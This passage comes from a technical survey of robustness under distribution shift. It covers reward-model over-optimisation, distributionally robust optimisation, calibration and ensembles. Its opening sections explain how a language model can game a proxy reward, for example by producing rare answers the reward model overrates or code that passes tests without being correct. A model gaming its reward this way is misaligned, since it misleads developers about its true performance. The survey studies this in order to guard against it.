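to the true reward. With β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, four rounds would add 1.88. They did not test this prediction, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Developers can also combine several reward models and trust their scores less where they disagree.

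Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model, but they still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for true reward. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

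*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) combines the amount of data and the amount of optimisation in one formula. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and found that performance grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, the data become the constraint, and a higher limit no longer helps. Extra data then help only slowly. Going from 100,000 comparisons to 10 billion doubles log M, which raises performance by about 41%. The formula levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves fall, but both imply that a given set of comparisons supports only a limited amount of optimisation.

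### When a KL penalty fails

Developers commonly try to prevent over-optimisation by subtracting a penalty from the reward, so that training maximises

average reward − λ KL(π‖π₀)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This keeps the language model's answers closer to those that the reward model knows. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the penalty worked like stopping early. It limited how far the model moved, but for a given distance it did not improve the gold reward. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

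Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential function. The language model can then raise its average reward by giving a few answers whose rewards are far too high, while leaving almost all its other answers unchanged.

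Suppose the original model gives an answer whose reward is too high by t with a probability of about 1/t². A new model gives such answers with a probability of 10/t, which adds about 10 to its average reward. If t is 1,000, 1% of the new model's answers are of this kind, and its KL divergence from the original is less than 0.1. If t is a million, one in 100,000 is, and the divergence is less than 0.0002. The reward gain stays the same while the KL penalty almost disappears, and the new model's answers are no better on average than the original's.

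If the original probability were e^(−t), a light tail, the divergence would be about 10 in both cases, so the same gain would incur a substantial penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise the best policy's true quality without limit.

They also tested real reward models. On 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests a light tail. Its scores for random text were harder to interpret. They then searched for text with an unusually high score. Using the best result 1% of the time would have increased the average reward by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

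The heavy-tailed case therefore looks like a possible danger rather than an explanation for the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. The theorem shows that bad policies with high rewards exist, but training may not find them. The favourable result for light tails, however, assumes that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. They recommend a light-tailed or bounded reward to rule out the worst case.

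### Rewards from automatic checks

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests. If the reward is always 0 or 1, no rare answer can earn an enormous reward. A fixed check is also not trained on example answers, so it does not become unreliable just because the language model's answers stop resembling them.

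But the check is still a proxy. A solution may reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and code may pass its tests while failing on cases they do not cover. Tests can also reject correct solutions, as the flawed SWE-bench tests did. A model trained on such tests would earn rewards for guessing the names of hidden functions and lose them for correct fixes that used other names.

Cui and colleagues used rewards of this kind and found that accuracy levelled off as the models' outputs became less varied. This resembles the weak version of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless but not harmful. However, they measured accuracy with the same kind of check that supplied the reward, so their results would not reveal harm that the check could not detect.

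## Optimising for the worst case over a set of distributions

When a score is flawed, engineers can optimise it less or replace it with an objective that accounts for possible differences between training and use. Control engineers adopted such objectives in the 1970s and 1980s, after controllers that were optimal in theory failed in simulations.

### Optimal controllers without a safety margin

A controller measures how a system is behaving and adjusts it, for example by moving an aircraft's rudder. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) design, engineers assume a linear model of the system and Gaussian noise, then calculate the controller that minimises the average squared error plus a penalty for control effort. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recount that an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations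 of moderately rough seas. They blame the failure on neglecting stability margins, which measure how far the real system can depart from the model before feedback makes it unstable.

An optimal controller that measures the system's whole state exactly is guaranteed to stay stable even if the system responds to commands half as strongly as the model predicts, or many times more strongly. An LQG controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that these controllers have no guaranteed margin for such errors.

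Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two state variables. Let m be the system's real response to commands divided by the response in the model. The controller can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df), with f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

where q is the weight on errors relative to control effort and σ is the strength of the noise that disturbs the system. If q and σ are both 1, the system becomes unstable when it responds about 5.6% more strongly than expected. If both are 100, 0.7% is enough, and if both are 10,000, 0.01% is enough. In this example, the more weight the designer puts on small errors, the less modelling error the controller tolerates. Doyle suggested making the estimates deliberately less optimal, by designing for extra noise that does not exist.

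Robust control made modelling error part of the design problem. Engineers specify a set of systems that might include the real one, and look for a controller that works for all of them. H∞ control, a leading method, minimises the largest amplification of a disturbance at any frequency, while LQG control minimises an average. Suppose one controller amplifies disturbances at three frequencies by factors of 1, 1 and 4, and another amplifies all three by 2.5. The first is better on average, with a mean square of 6 compared with 6.25, but the second has the smaller worst case.

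In *Robust and optimal control*, Doyle (1996) concedes that preparing for noise at the worst frequency would seem misguided on its own. Engineers accepted it because the same measure also handled errors in the model. By then, Doyle writes, the distinction between optimal and robust control had effectively disappeared. Robust designers were still optimising, but for a different objective.

### The largest expected loss

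Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) applies this idea to training data. Instead of minimising the average loss on one distribution, it solves

min over θ of max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

where θ stands for the model's settings, ℓ is the loss and 𝒬 is a set of distributions that the model might meet. For each candidate model, the inner maximum finds the distribution in 𝒬 with the highest expected loss. Training then looks for the model whose highest expected loss is lowest. If 𝒬 contains only the observed training data, this is empirical risk minimisation.

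Engineers can define 𝒬 as every distribution within a chosen divergence of the training data, where divergence measures how much two distributions differ. They can also divide the data into groups and let 𝒬 contain every mixture of those groups. A mixture's expected loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the highest group loss. Minimising the worst-case loss over mixtures therefore means minimising the highest group loss.

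Suppose that one group makes up 90% of the training data and another makes up 10%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the large group | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Loss on the small group | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Average loss in training | 0.150 | 0.205 |
| Loss on the worst group | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Empirical risk minimisation selects A and group DRO selects B. If the small group's share becomes p, the average losses are 0.1 + 0.5p for A and 0.2 + 0.05p for B, so B is better on average once the small group exceeds about 22% of cases. If an engineer expects the share to stay near 10%, choosing B means accepting an average loss 0.055 higher than A's for protection that may never be needed.

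### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a way to train large networks with this objective. The algorithm keeps a weight q for each group, and the weights always add up to 1. It repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the loss ℓ on that example and multiply the group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where η controls how fast the weights change.
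3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's new weight.

Suppose the current model is A, both weights start at 0.5, and η is 1. A typical example from the small group raises that group's weight to 0.65, and a typical example from the large group then lowers it to 0.62. The small group's weight would keep growing in this way, and later steps would increasingly favour that group, until its loss fell. An earlier algorithm switched to the worst group at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found was sometimes unstable. Their algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

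They tested it on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The spurious feature is the background in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so a model can learn to rely on them.

At first, group DRO made little difference on two of the three datasets. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% with both group DRO and ordinary training. The networks had fitted every training example almost perfectly, so there was hardly any loss left in any group for group DRO to reduce. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, the networks could no longer fit every example. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was then 86.7% with group DRO and 37.8% with ordinary training.

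The next comparison includes a simpler method that samples every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues tuned all three methods, using worst-group accuracy on held-out data to decide when to stop training.

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
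| CelebA, average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA, worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI, average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| MultiNLI, worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Sampling the groups equally produced most of the improvement on the image datasets. It failed on MultiNLI, apparently because it emphasised the rare group so much that performance on the others suffered. Group DRO adjusts each group's weight according to its loss, so it can stop favouring a rare group once the model has learned it.

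A small group's training loss is also a poor guide to its loss on new data. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, the adjustment is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and would be 0.027 for a group of 5,600. In one experiment on Waterbirds, such adjustments raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

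### The spread of the loss

For sets defined by divergence, the worst case has a simple approximate formula. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, use the chi-squared divergence. Let zᵢ be the loss on example i, and wᵢ its weight relative to its weight in the training data, so that the weights average 1. The set contains all weightings for which

½ × average of (wᵢ − 1)² ≤ r

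where r is the size of the set. If z̄ is the mean loss, the reweighted loss is

z̄ + average of (wᵢ − 1)(zᵢ − z̄)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term is at most √(2r) times s, the standard deviation of the losses. It reaches that maximum when

wᵢ = 1 + √(2r)(zᵢ − z̄)/s

As long as none of these weights is negative, the worst-case loss is exactly

z̄ + √(2r) × s

Otherwise it is somewhat lower. Minimising the worst case over a small chi-squared set is therefore roughly the same as minimising the mean of the loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation.

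In the two-group example, if every case in a group has the same loss, the standard deviation of the loss is 0.15 for A and 0.015 for B. B then has the lower worst-case loss once √(2r) exceeds about 0.41. At that threshold, the worst distribution in the set gives the small group a share of 22%, the share at which the two models have equal average losses.

This complicates the claim that removing variance makes models fragile. Variance here means the spread of the loss across cases, and reducing it is a form of robustness. The mean still matters, because a model with a loss of 0.3 on every case would have no spread but would be worse than B under any mix.

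Duchi and Namkoong choose r = ρ/n, where n is the number of examples and ρ is a constant, so their set of distributions shrinks as the data grow. This is suitable for protecting against an unrepresentative sample, which becomes less of a danger with more data. But more data from the old distribution does not reduce a distribution shift, so protecting against a shift requires a set that does not shrink. In their experiments, the method improved performance on rare classes and slightly reduced it on common ones.

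### Outliers, group labels and excessive caution

Giving more weight to examples with high losses protects rare cases, but it also amplifies the effect of labelling errors. Suppose 99 examples have a loss of 0.1 and one mislabelled example has a loss of 5. With √(2r) = 0.5, the formula for the weights raises the mislabelled example's weight from 1% to about 6% in the worst-case distribution, whereas trimming would delete the example.

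Groups reduce this problem because one wrong label affects the weights only through its group's average loss. The mislabelled example would raise that average from 0.1 to 0.105 in a group of 1,000, but to 0.19 in a group of 56. Engineers can also cap the loss used to set the weights. *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2020) suggests such a cap to speed up training, and it should also limit the influence of outliers.

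Another drawback of group DRO is that someone has to label each training example with its group. To label backgrounds, for example, the engineer must already suspect that they matter. Sagawa and colleagues reply that many known shifts match information that is often available, such as a patient's demographics or the laboratory batch. Their additional experiments also suggest that the groups need not be exactly right. The model does not need group labels once it is deployed.

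Sometimes the class labels can serve as groups. Zhang and colleagues point out that a standard ImageNet network with an average error of about 24% misclassifies about 80% of the images in some classes. A label shift towards those classes would greatly increase its error rate. But grouping by class does not address misleading backgrounds within a class.

The worst case may also be too unlikely to be worth preparing for. Thams and colleagues show that limiting the size of the set does not always exclude absurd cases. In a version of their laboratory-test example, they considered the worst subpopulations making up 20% of patients and still got a hospital that tests only healthy patients.

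Other researchers make the objective less pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues consider only label proportions within a chosen KL divergence of those in training, which stops the objective from depending entirely on the worst class. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, their method outperformed several others under adversarial changes in label proportions. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) minimises a quantile of the loss across sources of data. With the quantile set at 90%, training minimises the loss that the model should stay below in about 90% of new sources. This assumes that new sources come from the same population as the old ones, and an estimate based on three or four sources will be rough.

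### When ordinary training does as well

The strongest evidence against these methods comes from benchmarks. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets, each with several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. In each test, a model trains on all but one of a dataset's domains and then classifies images from the remaining one. The study compared ordinary training with eight methods designed for new domains, including group DRO, and allowed all nine the same number of attempts to find good settings. The comparison required training 45,900 networks.

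Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, group DRO 65.5%, and the best method 67.2%. Most of group DRO's deficit came from one dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% and ordinary training scored 41.2%. Without that dataset, the gap would have been about 0.4 points. The study attributes the strong performance of ordinary training partly to larger networks, data augmentation and careful tuning, and does not rule out that these could improve rival methods too.

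The study may have missed some robust models because of how it chose settings. Colored MNIST, a set of coloured digits, is the only one of the seven datasets in which the domain affects the relation between image and label. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features that have the same relation to the label in every domain. When the study chose settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, this method scored 51.8% on Colored MNIST and ordinary training scored 52.0%. When it chose them by accuracy on the test domain, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. Engineers usually can't choose settings the second way, because it requires labelled data from the new domain. But the difference supports Teney and colleagues' warning that selecting for in-distribution accuracy can discard robust models.

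DomainBed's tasks are also somewhat artificial, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could collect labelled cartoons. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, including Camelyon17, the set of tissue images from different hospitals. On all ten, ordinary training did substantially worse after the shift, and existing methods for handling shifts did not close the gap. On satellite images, for example, accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which performance fell, so WILDS does not show how common such falls are.

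They also distinguish sub-population shift, which group DRO protects against, from domain generalisation, in which the test data come from a new domain, such as another hospital. Group DRO offers no guarantee for a new domain, which may not resemble any mixture of the old ones. If a third group appeared in the two-group example, model A could easily have the lower loss on it. DomainBed's result is therefore good evidence against using group DRO for unfamiliar domains, but weak evidence against using it for known groups.

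Later studies of new domains have mostly matched DomainBed's results. *ERM++* (2023) tuned ordinary training further and outperformed the leading specialised methods of its time on the same benchmark. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tested models that infer what people are doing from their phones' motion sensors. When the models moved to a new dataset, no alternative objective did significantly better than ordinary training, and several did significantly worse. ERM++ had the largest average gain, but that gain was only 0.8 points and not statistically significant.

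Training did benefit from information about the domain in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025). It gave classifiers a short description of each image's style, such as "a pencil sketch", which usually improved accuracy on PACS, one of DomainBed's datasets. The largest pre-trained models gained little or nothing. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) notes that such models already do well on images like DomainNet's without further training, which makes these benchmarks less informative about them. It also reports that combining several models often improves results substantially where specialised objectives do not.

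### Highly optimized tolerance

Two decades after his counterexample, Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson proposed a more general theory of why optimised systems can be fragile, called highly optimized tolerance. In this theory, a designer with limited resources protects a system against expected disturbances in proportion to how much each contributes to the average loss. The system then copes well with common disturbances but may suffer badly from rare or unplanned ones.

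In a simplified version of one of the theory's standard examples, a forester has 4 km of firebreaks to divide between the north of a forest, where 90% of fires start, and the south, where the other 10% start. A fire in a region with r km of firebreaks causes a loss of 1/r. To minimise the average loss, the forester divides the firebreaks in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, putting 3 km in the north and 1 km in the south.

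| Plan | Average loss, 90% of fires in the north | Average loss, 90% of fires in the south |
|---|---|---|
| 3 km north, 1 km south | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| 2 km in each region | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The even split would be the DRO solution if the set contained every mixture of northern and southern fires. Its loss is 0.10 higher than the optimised plan's in the expected conditions and 0.43 lower if the pattern reverses. The optimised plan also makes rare fires larger. If there were more regions, a region where fires start a hundredth as often as in another would lose ten times as much in each fire. Carlson and Doyle used this kind of relation to explain why many designed systems have a heavy-tailed distribution of losses.

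Now suppose a third region has no recorded fires. Both plans leave it without firebreaks. The even split is more robust to changes in where the known fires start, but it doesn't protect against a fire outside the set the forester considered.

The argument applies to learned models only where improving one case makes another worse. The forester has a fixed 4 km, so every kilometre in the north is one fewer in the south. A large network often has enough capacity to improve on common and rare cases together, so the trade-off that the theory predicts often does not appear. Miller and colleagues found that networks that were more accurate before a shift were usually more accurate after it too.

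The trade-off between worst-group and average accuracy returns when a strong penalty prevents the network from fitting every group, or when the network must rely on either a spurious feature or a reliable one. In Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The engineers' choice of groups determined which failures the network could avoid.

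## Modelling uncertainty about the model and its answers

Distributionally robust training protects against shifts that engineers have listed in advance. A model that represents its own uncertainty might also help with unlisted shifts, by making fewer errors after the shift or by indicating which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

Suppose two networks each misread 40 of 100 snowy road signs. One gives every answer a confidence of 99%. The other gives about 95% to its correct answers and about 50% to its wrong ones. The second network is safer because a car using it can slow down when confidence is low.

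### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Uncertainty is epistemic if more data could remove it and aleatoric if not. A fair coin, for example, has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who finds a bent coin and knows nothing about the bend may also put the chance at 50%. A thousand tosses would change the estimate for the bent coin but not for the fair one.

A model that reads road signs can face both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If mud covers the last digit of a speed limit, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because no amount of training data will reveal the digit. If the model has never seen a Norwegian sign, its uncertainty is epistemic, and more data would help. Distribution shift mainly raises epistemic uncertainty, but a single probability of 50% doesn't show which kind caused it.

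### Calibration and proper scoring rules

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Engineers sort the answers into bins by confidence, and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 80 right, and gives another 100 at 60% and gets 60 right, its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

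A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

Proper scoring rules also reward informative forecasts. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. One example is the Brier score, (q − c)², where q is the stated probability and c is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

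p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is lowest at q = p. With p = 0.7, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 50% gives 0.25 and stating 100% gives 0.30. The absolute error |q − c| is not proper. Its expected value here is 0.7 − 0.4q, so the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. Another proper rule, the log loss, is −log of the probability given to what actually happened. It punishes confident errors much more severely, and without limit.

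### Confident answers far from the data

An ordinary classifier turns its internal scores into probabilities, and these often become more extreme as an input moves away from the training data. Suppose a model separates cats from dogs by weight alone, with

P(dog) = 1 / (1 + exp(8 − weight in kg))

The model gives an 8 kg animal a 50% chance of being a dog, a 10 kg animal an 88% chance, and a 500 kg horse a chance of practically 100%.

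*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that much larger networks behave the same way. A ReLU network, a very common type, divides its input space into regions and applies a linear formula plus a constant in each. The outermost regions extend forever, so along almost any direction away from the data, one class's score eventually outgrows the others and its probability approaches 100%.

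Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image can't move infinitely far from the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence on images, though confidence can still be high. Hein and colleagues propose training networks to give low confidence far from the data, and report that this works without raising the error rate on the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead proposes an extra class whose probability comes to dominate as the input moves away from the data. Both methods help users recognise unreliable answers on unfamiliar inputs, but neither helps the network classify those inputs correctly.

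### Averaging over models that fit the data

Several models can fit the same data and still disagree elsewhere. Suppose the training data consist of two points, y = 0 at x = 0 and y = 1 at x = 1. The models y = x, y = x² and y = x³ all fit them exactly. At x = 3 they predict 3, 9 and 27, and this disagreement is a sign that the data do not determine the answer.

Bayesian model averaging makes this systematic. Before training, a prior distribution p(w) gives a probability to every possible setting of the weights w. Training on the data D turns it into a posterior p(w|D), which favours settings that fit the data. The prediction is an average over all of them:

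p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw

No one can compute this integral exactly for a neural network. A deep ensemble is a substitute that takes less computation. To build one, engineers train several copies of a network from different random seeds and average their predicted probabilities.

The average can be split into the two kinds of uncertainty. If H is entropy, as defined earlier for language models, then

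H(average prediction) = average H(each prediction) + disagreement

Suppose two networks both give a muddy speed-limit sign a 50% chance of being a 30 limit and a 50% chance of being an 80 limit. The total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of their averaged prediction, is 0.69 nats. All of it comes from the uncertainty within each network's prediction, so it is aleatoric. If one network instead gives the 30 limit a 99% chance and the other gives it 1%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 0.69, but 0.64 of it comes from disagreement between the networks, which more data might resolve.

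Disagreement shows only how far the models in the ensemble differ from one another. If the true relation in the first example is y = sin(πx/2), it also passes through both training points, but its value at x = 3 is −1, outside the range of the three models' predictions. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure on a radial chirp, a synthetic wave pattern. The exact rule behind the pattern, once recovered from the training data, determined the answers to 56.3% of the distant test questions. Deep ensembles gave wrong answers to those same questions with high confidence. The paper concludes that a model can know that it is right only if it uses the correct underlying rule. One synthetic case is limited support for such a broad conclusion, but it does show that networks with the same architecture can extrapolate wrongly together.

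### Calibration as a shift grows

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of these methods under distribution shift. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they corrupted the test images in 16 ways at five levels of intensity. They compared an ordinary network with several alternatives, including:

- Temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's scores by a constant T chosen on held-out data. With T = 2, a two-class score that gave 98% confidence gives 88%. The most probable answer stays the same, so accuracy cannot change.
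- Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and averages the predictions over many runs.
- Deep ensembles of ten networks.

The table gives the median calibration error across the corrupted test sets, and the upper quartile, which a quarter of them exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
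| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method got worse as the shift grew, and good calibration on the original test set did not usually mean good calibration on shifted data. Temperature scaling beat the ensemble on the mildest CIFAR-10 shifts but did worse than it on the stronger ones, because its temperature was chosen for uncorrupted images.

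Ensembles also had the highest accuracy on the corrupted images. Extra size doesn't seem to explain this, since single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals under medium or strong shifts. Five members gave most of the gain. However, averaging usually improves in-distribution accuracy too, so we should expect some improvement after the shift. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) therefore tests ensembles for effective robustness.

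The ranking differed on data about clicks on advertisements, with category labels randomly replaced to simulate a shift. The ensemble's median calibration error was 0.100, compared with 0.097 for the ordinary network and 0.113 after temperature scaling. The ensemble still had the best median Brier score.

### Later tests on natural shifts

Artificial corruptions are an imperfect guide to natural shifts. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic changes, such as new medical scanners, hospitals and camera locations. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated after the shift than single models, whatever other calibration method the researchers used. Fine-tuned versions of large pre-trained models were better calibrated than models trained from scratch.

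Roschewitz and colleagues found that the most effective correction for single models was to add a few photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the held-out data used to fit the temperature. This improved calibration on shifted data, even for medical images, but often worsened it on unshifted data. In ensembles, adding the photographs tended to harm calibration, and ordinary temperature scaling of each member before averaging worked better.

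They also compared training objectives that discourage extreme probabilities. One combined label smoothing with entropy regularisation, which rewards the network for spreading probability over several answers. Without later correction, models trained from scratch this way had the lowest calibration error after the shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two tasks, the error was half that of ordinary training. Accuracy was about the same for all the objectives. Preserving variation in the outputs therefore made the models' confidence more reliable without making their answers more robust. The calibration advantage largely disappeared after temperature scaling or a similar correction.

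Results on satellite images were less encouraging. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that convert images into features. They trained a small classifier on top of each unchanged encoder, then added simulated cloud, motion blur or sensor noise to the test images. Under medium cloud, temperature scaling slightly increased the average calibration error, from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders pre-trained on satellite or aerial images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose encoders.

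Ensembles helped only partly. For one encoder, an ensemble lowered the calibration error by 0.026 under medium cloud but raised it by 0.027 under the heaviest cloud. The members of each ensemble shared one frozen encoder, so they used the same image features and their predictions had little room to differ. This may explain why ensembles did better in Roschewitz and colleagues' study, where whole networks differed. A Gaussian-process classifier, which models uncertainty explicitly, roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud, but on clean images its calibration error was 0.108, compared with 0.036 for the ordinary classifier.

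Lehmann and colleagues suggest a reason for the overconfidence. The satellite encoders' features changed less when the images were corrupted, yet lost just as much information about the task. The small classifier on top therefore received little signal that the images were corrupted. This evidence is only a correlation across encoders, and one encoder, Panopticon, was the least overconfident even though its features changed little.

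### When Bayesian averaging causes errors

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reports that a faithful Bayesian average was less robust to shift than the single most probable setting of the weights, which is roughly what ordinary training with a penalty on large weights finds. This is the opposite of what we would expect if representing uncertainty more faithfully gave better protection against shift. The average was computed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive method that samples weights from something close to the true posterior.

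The Bayesian average was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the single network on clean CIFAR-10 images, but on the most heavily pixelated images it scored 44% and the single network 69%. When networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on photographed house numbers, a Bayesian convolutional network was nearly 20 points behind. In some tests with fog or altered brightness, one Bayesian version did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90%.

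In MNIST, the corner pixels of every training image are black, with a value of zero. The network multiplies each pixel by a weight, and any weight times zero is zero, so the training data carry no information about the corner weights. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for these weights equals their prior. Their most probable setting, by contrast, is the peak of the prior, which is normally zero.

Suppose one unit of the network computes

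max(0, 1 + wx)

where x is a corner pixel and w has a standard normal prior. In training x is always 0, so the unit's output is 1 whatever w is. If noise then raises x to 5 (in whatever units the network uses), the single network has w = 0 and still outputs 1. The Bayesian average is

E[max(0, 1 + 5w)] ≈ 2.53

The random weights don't cancel out, because the unit cuts off negative values and keeps positive ones. In a model that is linear in its weights, they would cancel and leave the average prediction unchanged.

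Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant in training, even if every pixel varies. Noise tends to break such regularities, and the Bayesian networks were especially vulnerable to it. Shifting or rotating the digits mostly preserves the regularities, and the Bayesian networks were more competitive under those changes. Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member's weights are close to a most probable setting, which is near zero in the directions that never varied in training.

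The remedy is a different prior for the first layer of weights:

w ~ N(0, αΣ + εI)

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the scale and ε is a small constant. In a direction where the inputs never varied, the prior variance is only ε, so the weights stay close to zero. This made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles in several tests, but it did not fully solve the problem. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian average still did worse than the single network. With a convolutional network on MNIST, the new prior alone brought little improvement, and a second adjustment was necessary.

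It was reasonable for the original prior to treat the corner weights as unknown, because the training data gave no evidence about them, but averaging over their possible values added noise to the network's answers. The new prior assumes that whatever never varied in training doesn't matter, which is sensible for black corners but not for every shift. These results come mostly from small networks, since even those took hours on eight processors. They show that Bayesian averaging can cause more errors, but they don't measure how well the same networks could estimate the chance of those errors.

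### Combining standard and robust models

An ensemble can combine models of different designs. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) combined a standard model with one trained to be robust, for example by avoiding spurious features. Before averaging the two models' probabilities, they adjusted each model's confidence to match its accuracy on familiar data, because an overconfident model would otherwise dominate the average.

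| Model | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% |

Averaged over 11 natural shifts, the ensemble had the best accuracy on both shifted and unshifted data, although the engineers built it without any shifted data. Here, modelling confidence did reduce errors.

The earlier classifiers for two animals, one using shape (75% accurate in training) and one using the background (95%), show when averaging probabilities works. If the animal is in front of a plain wall, the background classifier gives each animal 50%. The average probability for the correct animal is then (75% + 50%)/2 = 62.5%, so the ensemble picks the same animal as the shape classifier. If the animal is in the other animal's habitat, the background classifier gives the correct animal only 5%. The average is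 then (75% + 5%)/2 = 40%, and the ensemble is wrong although the shape classifier is right.

Kumar, Ma and colleagues found this pattern in their analysis and experiments. The ensemble did well when spurious features were missing or weaker after the shift. But calibration on familiar data can't show that a feature now points to the wrong answer, and on three artificial shifts where the spurious features did so, the ensemble's accuracy was between those of its two members.

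### Ensembles of reward models

The same reasoning applies to the reward models that developers use to train language models. Suppose three reward models each score one answer 2, and score another answer 6, 1 and 0. The second answer has the higher average (2.33), but its scores vary widely. A cautious developer can use the lowest score instead, which ranks the first answer higher, by 2 to 0. This makes the language model less likely to learn to exploit a flaw that only one reward model has.

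How much an ensemble can help depends on how far its members share their errors. If k scores each have an error variance of σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average score has an error variance of

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

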